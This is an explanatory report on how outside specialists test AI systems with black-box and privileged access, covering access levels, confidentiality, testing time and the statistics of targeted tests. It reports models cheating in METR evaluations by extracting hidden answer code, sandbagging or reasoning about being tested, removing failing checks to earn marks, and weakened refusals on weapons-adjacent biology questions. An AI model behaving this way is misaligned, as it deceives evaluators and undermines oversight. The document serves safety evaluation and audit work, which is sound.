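# Expert access to black-box AI systems: how outside specialists test them and how confidentiality is protected

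## What black-box testing by outside experts is

Black-box testing means studying an AI system only through its inputs and outputs. The tester sends the system a question, a job application or a medical image, records the output, and draws conclusions without seeing the code, the training data or the weights (the learned numbers that determine what the system does). Anyone with an account can do a simple version of this. Outside experts are specialists who do not work for the system's developer, which controls access to it. They often get more access than ordinary users, such as to an unreleased version or one with its filters off.

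In a typical case, during one week in April 2026, OpenAI let SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, use two checkpoints (versions saved during development) of its model GPT-5.5 before release, and switched off the filter that normally blocks biological content. Three SecureBio biologists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory work spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the checkpoints to learn how readily they would answer high-risk questions and how extensive their knowledge was. Given a set of samples and a research aim, one checkpoint proposed experiments that largely matched a real, still unpublished follow-up study. On requests closer to weapons work, both mostly kept to general concepts and left out practical detail, though harmless-sounding framing sometimes weakened the refusal. One checkpoint also misread a paper and repeated the error until the expert pointed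 it out. SecureBio judged that such answers would probably help a novice little and might help an experienced actor more, by identifying research bottlenecks and guiding the use of biological design software.

### Four kinds of access

The biologists reached these findings by typing prompts and reading the responses. Other arrangements give testers more access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the first three terms below from software testing and added the fourth.

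| Access | What the tester gets | Example of what the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the tester's choice | The score a hiring system gives to an invented application |
| Grey-box | The same, plus a limited view of the internals | The probability a language model assigned to each possible next word |
| White-box | The full system, including weights and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | The activity inside the network while it produces a refusal |
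| Outside-the-box | Material about how the developer built and deploys the system | The formula a social network uses to rank posts |

The last example comes from Facebook. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recount that around 2017 the News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes in ranking posts. The change unintentionally amplified emotional content, and the company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook noticed the problem in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider watching the feed might have seen a surplus of angry posts, but would have had to guess the cause.

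Researchers define the types of access differently. Casper and colleagues count source code as outside-the-box access, while Cen and Alur count it as white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow black-box access to include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that ordinary users often cannot see. A tester with strictly black-box access can therefore still have a good deal that no customer has. The term "black-box" describes only how far inside the model the tester can look, not which version the tester queries, how much the developer explains or how many days the work may take. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat model access, information and time as separate dimensions before combining them into three levels, AL1 to AL3.

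### What an ordinary account lacks

Privileged access is any access beyond that of an ordinary user or customer. Its most obvious benefit is that testers can find a dangerous capability before the developer releases the system, when the finding can still inform the release decision.

The commercial product's safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) also limit what the model will do. When the model refuses a request, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could have done without them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in one of SecureBio's tests, on work with high-risk human pathogens, so its score is based on the few it answered. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint, with the content filter off, refused 0.1% of the same questions. But it still had its refusal training, and in open conversation two of the three biologists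 found it hard to establish how much it knew about their specialities. To avoid this problem, developers sometimes give testers a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones.

Testers also need to be able to query a model many times. SecureBio asks a model each of the 322 questions in its virology test at least ten times, so a single score is based on at least 3,220 answers. Charnock and colleagues warn that the rate limits on commercial access may keep testers from reaching statistically significant results. The model also needs to stay the same throughout the test. In 2025 SecureBio staff used the ordinary ChatGPT platform to test a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and runs code. According to OpenAI's system card (the technical report published with a release), the product's behaviour apparently changed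 during testing. It began to answer after one reasoning step of about 15 seconds, and its scores on the affected questions fell below those of an older model.

Outside experts who test without the developer's permission risk losing their accounts, because a monitoring system may not distinguish a virologist who asks how to assemble a virus from an attacker who asks the same thing. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) also lists claims for breach of contract and for circumventing terms of service among the risks to researchers, and records proposals for a safe harbour, a legal shield for research into AI risks. Testers with the developer's consent can ask their questions directly, without the pretexts that others use. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological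 weapons* (2026), the geneticist Kevin Esvelt has probed public chatbots while posing as a crime writer or an ethicist.

### Who grants access and who receives it

The developer of a frontier language model usually decides which outsiders can test it. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked about outside testing before release, OpenAI named the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and three independent organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Outside assessors received early checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model and the candidates for final release. Developers also give access to individual specialists, often as paid consultants.

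In 2026 some of this work moved inside the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who work within the company's premises or systems under agreed rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

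In other cases, the law can require outside testing. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms. In a lawsuit, a judge may order a developer to let a court-appointed expert or a party's expert examine a system.

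Who hires the expert affects both independence and access. Cen and Alur use "external auditor" for an independent party that the audited organisation hires, and "third-party auditor" for one it does not hire, such as a regulator, journalist or non-profit. OpenAI calls all its assessors "third party" and offers to pay them all, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result. By Cen and Alur's definitions, assessors who accept payment are external auditors. A journalist who tests a system without telling the company has no obligations to it, but usually has only the access available to the public.

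### Forms of outside assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts the company's work with outside experts into three forms. One is *independent evaluation*, in which an outside team tests a model with its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about a capability or risk. METR's measurements of how long a task an AI agent can complete fit this description, as does SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5, which included automated tests as well as the biologists' conversations with the model.

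A *methodology review* examines the developer's tests instead of repeating them. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained them further to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them, at worst, as tools for biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure to reproduce that experiment, so over several weeks OpenAI showed assessors its method and results and collected their recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. Because the assessors relied mostly on outside-the-box material, their conclusions depended on OpenAI's experiments, unlike those of an independent evaluation.

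In *subject-matter-expert probing*, specialists try realistic tasks from their own field on the model and record their judgements in a structured survey. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biologists a helpful-only model and asked them to work through scenarios of their own design. The biologists scored the uplift, meaning how much the model would help compared with doing the task without it, for someone like themselves and for a novice.

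OpenAI separates all three from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or to defeat its safeguards. A biologist probing a helpful-only model measures how much help the model could give without restraints, while a red teamer attacking the released product measures how well the restraints work. Others use the term more loosely. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic reports an "expert red teaming" exercise in which more than a dozen specialists worked with a helpful-only version and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4, with a median of 2. OpenAI would call this expert probing. To compare the two companies' reports, a reader has to check which model the experts used and what they scored.

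### Competing interests

The parties to all these arrangements have different things to protect. The developer has trade secrets, and it also has public safety reasons to be cautious, since a helpful-only model would assist a malicious tester as readily as an honest one. Even plain queries carry some risk. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out in *Auditing AI* that an unlimited number of queries could in theory allow someone to reconstruct a model, and they suggest that a cap may be appropriate. A cap would make it harder to collect the large samples that a precise test needs.

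Outside experts also have material to keep confidential. SecureBio keeps several of its question sets private because a model trained on them can score well from memory. Sending such questions to a developer's servers gives the developer access to them. OpenAI offers some testers zero data retention, under which it stores neither their inputs nor the model's outputs. Experts' independence is harder to protect by technical means. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post because METR had received sensitive information. OpenAI describes such reviews as checks for confidentiality and accuracy, but readers of the approved text cannot see what, if anything, the reviews changed.

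The public needs findings it can rely on, but outside testing does not always provide them. In 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before release. He told The New York Times that the chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment and how to release it in a transit system. The company added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product, so nobody outside the company can check whether it fixed the problem. Relman also asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name for fear of inspiring an attack, and contract reform would not and should not have made that name public.

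Some terms serve more than one party. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay keeps a working attack from spreading, and it also gives the developer some control over when bad news appears. For its embedded pilot, Apollo Research secured the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), so readers can at least judge how much the testers could have found.

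### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Developers will resist handing over everything, so it is useful to know the minimum access an audit needs. Cen and Alur approach this by elimination. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring system discriminates, and receives only the training data. Developers can build both a discriminatory and a non-discriminatory system from the same data, depending on the choices they make later, so the data cannot show which kind they built. The training procedure, which is arguably the developer's most valuable intellectual property, and the model's architecture without the learned weights are also insufficient, because each is compatible with many finished systems that behave differently. Only access to the trained model provides evidence about the particular system that will make the decisions.

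Black-box access is the weakest form of access to the trained model. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car, where fuller access would mean inspecting every component. They see several advantages in stopping there:

- The developer discloses little about its technology or data.
- The auditor can test situations that have not yet arisen, including before release.
- One standard test can serve many systems, and it survives a change of architecture as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form.
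- Software is easy to question repeatedly. Auditing a human hiring department the same way would mean assembling everyone involved, who could then misreport their real preferences.

A common fairness criterion shows how far outputs can go. Statistical parity requires the rates at which a system selects members of two groups to differ by no more than a chosen tolerance η:

|P(selected | group 1) − P(selected | group 2)| ≤ η

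An auditor can estimate both rates by submitting applications and counting the selections, provided the applications resemble the real pool of candidates. Local Law 144 concerns such outcomes, and Cen and Alur doubt that an audit under the law needs more than black-box access.

Cen and Alur's argument is weaker where they call the results "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That assumes the developer submits the same system it deploys, and they list manipulation by developers as an open problem. It also assumes the system behaves the same way during tests as it does outside them. A fixed scoring formula does, but a language model may underperform when it detects an evaluation, which is one reason OpenAI lets some assessors read the chain of thought.

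Cen and Alur treat black-box access as a minimum. Auditors cannot tell from outputs what a developer intended, which much of US law considers in deciding culpability, or whether it followed good practice. Casper and colleagues go further and argue that black-box access is not enough for any rigorous audit. The NTIA says the access auditors need depends on what they are trying to establish. Inputs and outputs may be enough to establish unlawful discrimination. But one group told the agency that auditors would need the same access as a thief who had stolen the weights to judge how much damage a malicious user could do with an advanced model.

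## What access the expert is given

Developers grant each type of access separately. Each type lets the expert find something and exposes the developer, or sometimes the expert, to some risk.

### The version and its safeguards

"The model" can mean an early checkpoint, a release candidate (a version the company may ship) or the deployed system with all its filters. Early checkpoints leave time to act on a finding, and a series of them can show when a behaviour first appeared. Anthropic used several versions in its own check of whether Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy in dangerous-capability tests. According to the company's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), it sampled 1,000 transcripts of tests on two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only version, and had another model grade them.

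Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for a long time, and Apollo expects some of the worst loss-of-control risks to arise during that period.

Results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released product. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. When o3 went on sale the following April, OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different and that customers could not use the computing power used for the preview. The difference is not always so large. The Decoder reported in 2025 that a former technical employee called testing on checkpoints bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints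 were nearly identical to the final models. An outsider can settle such a dispute only by testing both the checkpoint and the final model, as o3's assessors were able to do. Sharing an early checkpoint also carries a commercial risk for the developer, because it shows what the company is about to release.

The expert also needs to know which safeguards are active. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version was far from able to do this, and the fully trained model refused the tasks. Testing only the helpful-only version would not have shown the refusals that users encounter.

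Safeguards come in layers, so a developer can remove the refusal training and leave the filters on, or the reverse. An expert who can switch the filters on and off can compare the results to measure what the filters contribute. This access is riskier than most other kinds of access. A malicious tester could misuse it, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a leaked record of how testers got past a filter would help attackers do the same.

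### Reasoning and probabilities

A model may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, is declining to share it, or is sandbagging (performing below its ability because it detected a test). Reading its chain of thought can help testers tell which. During its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, which a tester with access to only the final answers could easily have missed.

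The expert also needs to know how the developer treated the model's reasoning during training. If a company penalises a model for suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them down. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had not trained against the chain of thought. The developer's risk in sharing the reasoning is mainly commercial, since a competitor could train its own model on the raw text.

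Output probabilities make some measurements much cheaper. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question with probability *p*. An expert who sees only the answers has to ask *n* times and count, which gives an estimate with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For *p* = 0.5 and ten attempts, the error is about 0.16, so the estimate is rough. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the model answers immediately with a single token, the expert can read *p* from one query. A model that first writes several pages of reasoning can reach different answers on different runs, so the expert still has to sample many of them. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers also used log-probabilities to infer details of a model's size and architecture.

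### Settings, tools and volume

A small change in configuration can affect a score more than a change of model. On one benchmark reported by R&D World, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 88.0. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.9 in a mode that hands parts of the work to subagents (further copies of the model). An expert who does not know which mode the interface uses cannot tell whether a difference of one or two points comes from the model or the mode.

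Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At zero, the model almost always picks the likeliest token, so repeated queries return nearly the same text and may never produce a harmful answer that appears occasionally at the normal setting. Reasoning effort, meaning how much reasoning a model may do before it answers, can also affect whether a tester sees such an answer. Giving experts control over these settings carries modest risks, mainly computing costs and the disclosure of modes that the company has not announced.

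Many tests also need tools. An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets it run code, browse the web and continue from one step to the next. A capable model can perform badly with a poor scaffold. OpenAI therefore gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also benefit from seeing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, because it can show that a failure came from an instruction rather than a lack of ability. Giving experts this access has risks, since the developer may reveal scaffolding that competitors would like to copy, and an agent with tools can do damage outside the test.

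The query limit determines how rare a behaviour the expert can detect. If a model gives a dangerous answer on average once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of missing it. With 3,000 queries, the chance falls to about 5%. Higher limits use more of the developer's computing power and make it easier to copy the model from its outputs.

Zero data retention keeps the tester's questions private, but it leaves the developer with no transcript to consult if somebody misuses a helpful-only model or if the tester and developer disagree about what the model answered.

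### The developer's results and staff

Internal test results can rescue an evaluation that would otherwise fail. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating:

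- 11.3 hours if each attempt to cheat counted as a failure
- 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts
- more than 270 hours if they counted as successes

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's access prevented a misleading headline number, but its conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's own measurements.

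Internal material can also lead an expert to reject the developer's argument. In a section of its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section with additional non-public documents from the company and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Developers can disclose much less than that. For an earlier evaluation, OpenAI only attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own, according to Charnock and colleagues. Full transcripts let an expert check whether a model scored low on an internal test because of a real limit or because the test was poor, but they may contain hazardous details about pathogens or about weaknesses in the safeguards.

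Someone at the developer also has to explain what the expert is given. During the o3 and o4-mini evaluation, OpenAI gave METR context to help it interpret its results. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one liaison, a practice from assessments in other industries, because answering questions takes time from staff who are often busy with the release. They also warn that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. A subtler risk is that the expert may come to rely on the developer's explanation of an awkward result.

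### The levels AL1 to AL3

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of advanced models, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy in January 2026 to fill this gap. They grade model access from black-box to white-box, and the disclosure of information as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. The information covers training data, deployment configuration, internal evaluations and safety measures. They add time as a third dimension and define three levels, each of which includes the access granted at the level before.

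| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, topics excluded from the training data, brief statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | At least 20 working days | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning (further training on the tester's data), log-probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Adds tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days | A significant jump in capability |
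| AL3 | Adds full access to internal activity and to the filters, and fine-tuning towards any goal the tester defines | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 working days | A step change in capability, a release decision that depends on the result, or reliable privacy tools for white-box work |

The main argument for moving up the levels is that more access reduces false negatives, which are real dangers that testers miss. Nobody can try every possible input, so a black-box finding of "no danger" depends on which prompts the tester thought of. Fine-tuning reduces that dependence, because a little training can bring out an ability that no prompt had revealed. White-box access lets researchers manipulate the model's internal activity directly. In studies of models with public weights, this exposed harmful behaviour that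 black-box testing had missed. More access can also reduce false alarms, since testers with time and context can repeat a surprising result before they report it.

The evidence is weaker for AL3 than for the lower levels. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on a closed model, so its benefits for closed models had to be extrapolated from open ones. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, and cite cases where developers had already granted access to fine-tuning or log-probabilities.

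Their treatment of time is less convincing. They say AL1 leaves too little time to design new tests or repeat old ones, yet they give it the same minimum as AL2, 20 working days, which they elsewhere consider long enough for both. The two levels therefore differ only in access and information.

A developer can also mix levels of access. For example, it can offer log-probabilities to a tester who has only a few days, so that the tester needs fewer samples. Extra documents would help such a tester less because there is no time to read them. Some kinds of access cannot replace others. Even a tester with the full training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) through black-box queries.

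### What developers granted in two cases

For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI varied outside organisations' access according to what they were testing. The organisations tested long-running autonomous work, scheming and deception, the planning of laboratory experiments, and offensive hacking. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, selected internal results showing where it saw improvement, and zero data retention where they needed it. Those testing biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safeguards. Several others received the chain of thought so they could look for sandbagging and scheming. By default, OpenAI gives assessors only models that it intends for the public, but it gives them more access when the evaluation requires it. As a group, the GPT-5 testers had most of the model access in the taxonomy's AL1, though a single organisation may have had only part of it.

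METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise with broader access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR wanted to assess the companies rather than a particular release, so it needed to know about the people and monitoring systems around the models. The three levels hardly cover this kind of information. The closest item is the rules on employees' access to the models, which AL3 includes.

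### Time

The case for a long testing period rests partly on GPT-4. Unnamed sources cited by TechBriefly (2025) said testers had six months before its release and found concerning capabilities only after two months. If they are right, a test lasting a few weeks would have missed those capabilities.

By 2025 access periods were much shorter. METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before release. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. For o3, TechBriefly reported that some testers had under a week, while OpenAI's system card puts METR's work on o3 and o4-mini at 15 days. METR complained publicly about this evaluation, saying in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time ...* (2025) that it had worked in "a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds, and that more effort would probably have produced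 higher scores. The published estimate, that o3 could complete tasks of about 90 minutes half the time, was therefore closer to a lower bound than a measure of the model's full ability. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, defended the company's balance between speed and thoroughness.

In one to three weeks, an outside team can run public benchmarks and its existing tests, and try the obvious attacks. It can rarely build a new test or a better scaffold, or repeat runs that failed. This is why the Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. But longer periods can delay a release and tie up staff, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the tested version no longer resembles the final one.

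Experts' access varied in length and scope in 2026. METR's exercise with the four companies had a four-week assessment window, from 16 February to 16 March. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and a joint effort with Redwood Research at OpenAI also lasted three weeks, according to METR. In November, Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, but by December it was saying that OpenAI had narrowed their access, as reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

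None of these longer projects tested a single model before its release, and the improvement is hard to see in pre-release tests. SecureBio's biologists had one week with GPT-5.5 in April, about as long as METR had with GPT-4.5 the year before. METR's summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol does not include the length of the testing period.

Some researchers want much more time than this. METR has estimated that a full outside investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period before a developer may use a substantially more capable model internally for anything but safety tests. The waiting period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents or long tasks, take longer to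 appear.

### A worked access request

Suppose a team of virologists has 300 unpublished questions about practical laboratory problems. They want to know whether a developer's new model would solve more of these problems than the model it already sells if the safeguards failed. The minimum access needed to answer this is as follows.

| Item | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|
| A helpful-only version of the release candidate, with filters off and no updates during the test | A refusal would count as a wrong answer, and an update would mix two models in one score |
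| The current model in the same form | Otherwise a difference in refusals could pass for a difference in ability |
| The same high reasoning effort and the same temperature for both | A change of setting can move a score more than a change of model |
| 7,200 queries | 300 questions × 10 attempts × 2 models makes 6,000, plus a fifth for failed runs |
| Raw chain of thought for wrong answers | The virologists can look for signs that a model knew the answer and withheld it |
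| Zero data retention | The questions remain usable for the next model |
| One technical contact | Somebody has to fix faults and confirm that each helpful-only version performs as well as its ordinary counterpart on harmless questions |
| A yes-or-no statement on whether internal results conflict with the team's | A conflict would point to an error on one side, and the developer need not hand over its own tests |
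| Ten working days | Two to connect and try out the interface, three to run the questions, five to read wrong answers and repeat failed runs |

Ten days is half the period in the Code of Practice. It is realistic only because the questions already exist, and a team that had to write them first would need far longer.

The request leaves out log-probabilities because both models reason at length before they answer. It also leaves out tools, so the result would not cover a model that can search the web or run biological design software. The team does not ask for weights or training data either, and would not need them if the new model scores clearly higher. If it scores no higher, the model may still have abilities that prompting did not bring out, and the team would have a reason to ask for fine-tuning, which is part of AL2.

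## How a targeted test is designed and what its result can show

The virologists in that example could list what they needed because they already had a precise question. A targeted test answers one stated question about a system's behaviour, and most of the work in designing one is turning a general worry into a claim that the system's outputs could contradict. NAAIMES, a network of government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, describes the main steps for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers only automatically scored tests that use existing question sets, but most of the steps also apply to tests that experts write themselves.

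### From a worry to a claim

Suppose a hospital plans to put a chatbot on its website but worries that it might reassure someone who is having a heart attack, so it hires an outside expert to test it. The result will decide whether the chatbot goes live, so the expert should test the finished product with its filters on, because patients will use that version, and should count dangerous failures instead of grading the general quality of the answers.

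"The chatbot is safe" is too vague to test, because no particular reply would contradict it. A better claim is that when a message describes symptoms for which the hospital's guidelines require an emergency call, the chatbot recommends the call more than 99% of the time. The expert should also write down what the claim doesn't cover, which here includes photographs, other languages, later turns in the conversation and whether patients follow the advice.

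### Version, inputs and comparison

The expert then fixes the model's version and settings and records them, along with the company serving it. NAAIMES warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one has compressed the weights to save money. Before the main run, the expert can check for a degraded copy by running a few questions and comparing the results with published scores.

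Some testers lower a model's temperature to make the results less noisy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour being tested. In one of Miller's examples, a model averages 67% on true-or-false questions at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

The inputs should resemble the messages that patients will send. Public test sets often don't resemble ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur had no data on those. Anonymised messages from the hospital's telephone advice line would be a better source than textbook cases.

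A test of a model's maximum ability needs a second set of questions. Testers adjust the prompts and settings until the model performs well, and if they use the same questions for the reported score, that score will be too high. NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, keeping 20–30% of the questions unseen until the final run. With 300 questions, that leaves only 60 to 90 for the reported score, so a small question set may not be enough for both adjusting the setup and measuring the result.

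Testers also need something to compare a score with. The hospital could use the nurses on its advice line, another chatbot or a fixed limit such as the 1% in the claim. In other cases, the law or a regulator may set the limit. Comparing two systems usually takes far more data than checking one against a limit. By Kaur's calculations, 299 trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 0.5% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time, a tester needs about 3,679 trials on each. Testers can estimate the difference more precisely by giving both models the same questions and comparing their scores question by question. In an example of Miller's where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

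### Scoring, running and reporting

Experts should set the scoring rule before they see any replies. The hospital's expert, for instance, has to decide whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" counts as a failure. If the expert decides this after seeing how often the chatbot writes it, they can choose the rule that gives the result they prefer, even without meaning to. Preregistration guards against this. In the form NAAIMES describes, the testers document and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they connect to the model.

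In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) preregistered three hypotheses about a method for forecasting how often OpenAI's models misbehave in use. One was that the method would be more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. The data for GPT-5.4 did not support this hypothesis, and the OpenAI team reported that result alongside its successes.

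A language model can score thousands of replies, but the tester should check its scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Experts score the replies that only a specialist can judge. A small trial run helps catch faults before the main run. The tester then sends each input several times, because replies vary even at a temperature of zero, and keeps the full transcripts.

The tester then reads the replies by hand. Some apparent failures turn out to be scoring errors, such as a reply that told the patient to call an ambulance in words the automatic scorer missed. The tester also needs to check the passes, because correcting only the false failures would make the system look better than it is. NAAIMES lists ways models have earned marks without doing the task, including looking up the answers online and removing the checks their code was failing.

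The final report should give the result together with the access behind it. The hospital's might read as follows:

> We tested the chatbot's March version with its filters on. It failed to recommend an emergency call in 0 of 300 independent cases from the advice line. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate for such messages is 1.0%. We saw only the final replies and could not confirm that the developer left the version unchanged during the test.

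Developers' own reports rarely give the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a harm rate. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one harm rate reported with both.

### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. They write the requirement as a function *g* of the system *f*, defined so that the system complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. In the hospital's case, *g*(*f*) is the failure rate minus 1%. The auditor begins with a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. There are two candidates:

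- **Presumption of compliance**, *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. The auditor has to show that the system breaks the rule.
- **Presumption of non-compliance**, *g*(*f*) > 0. The developer has to show that the system meets it.

Cen and Alur compare this choice to a legal presumption, which determines who bears the burden of proof. The test has four other parts: the evidence, a rule for deciding from it, an accepted chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis (often 5%), and a model. The model is a set of assumptions about how the evidence was produced, such as that the test messages are representative of real ones.

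The presumption can decide the outcome. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, a run of 300 trials has a 4.9% chance of producing no failures and a 3.3% chance of producing seven or more. With a tolerance of 5%, the verdicts are therefore:

| Failures in 300 trials | Compliance presumed | Non-compliance presumed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 1 to 6 | Pass | Fail |
| 7 or more | Fail | Fail |

The burden of proof also affects what the developer will disclose. If the auditor has to prove a violation, a small test favours the developer. With a 1% limit on failures and only 20 trials, the auditor would need two failures to reject compliance, and a system that fails 5% of the time would pass about 74% of the time. If the developer has to prove compliance, it has a reason to supply more evidence.

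The rules for New York City's Local Law 144, for example, call for enough historical data to make a bias audit "statistically significant", but they do not specify the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that, under a presumption of compliance, this gives employers a reason to hand over as little data as possible. Moreover, a significant result normally means that the evidence is strong enough to reject the null hypothesis, so no test can give a significant confirmation of it. If an auditor presumed compliance and kept collecting data on a fair hiring tool until the result became significant, that result would be a false positive.

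For Cen and Alur, the right presumption depends on the context. Presuming non-compliance makes sense for a release decision in which a mistake could kill people and the developer can generate evidence cheaply. It is harder to justify when the result leads directly to a fine. Audits of many requirements need extra care under either presumption. If a system meets ten requirements and an auditor tests each independently with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

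### How much a clean result shows

If a system fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
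| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If 300 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. It may also be far below this upper limit, or zero. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, so an expert who expects one failure should plan for at least 473 trials to keep the limit below 1%.

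Stating several limits at once takes more trials. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes the standard correction, which divides the 5% chance of error among the limits. For ten limits of 1% to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 528 clean trials instead of the 299 needed for a single limit.

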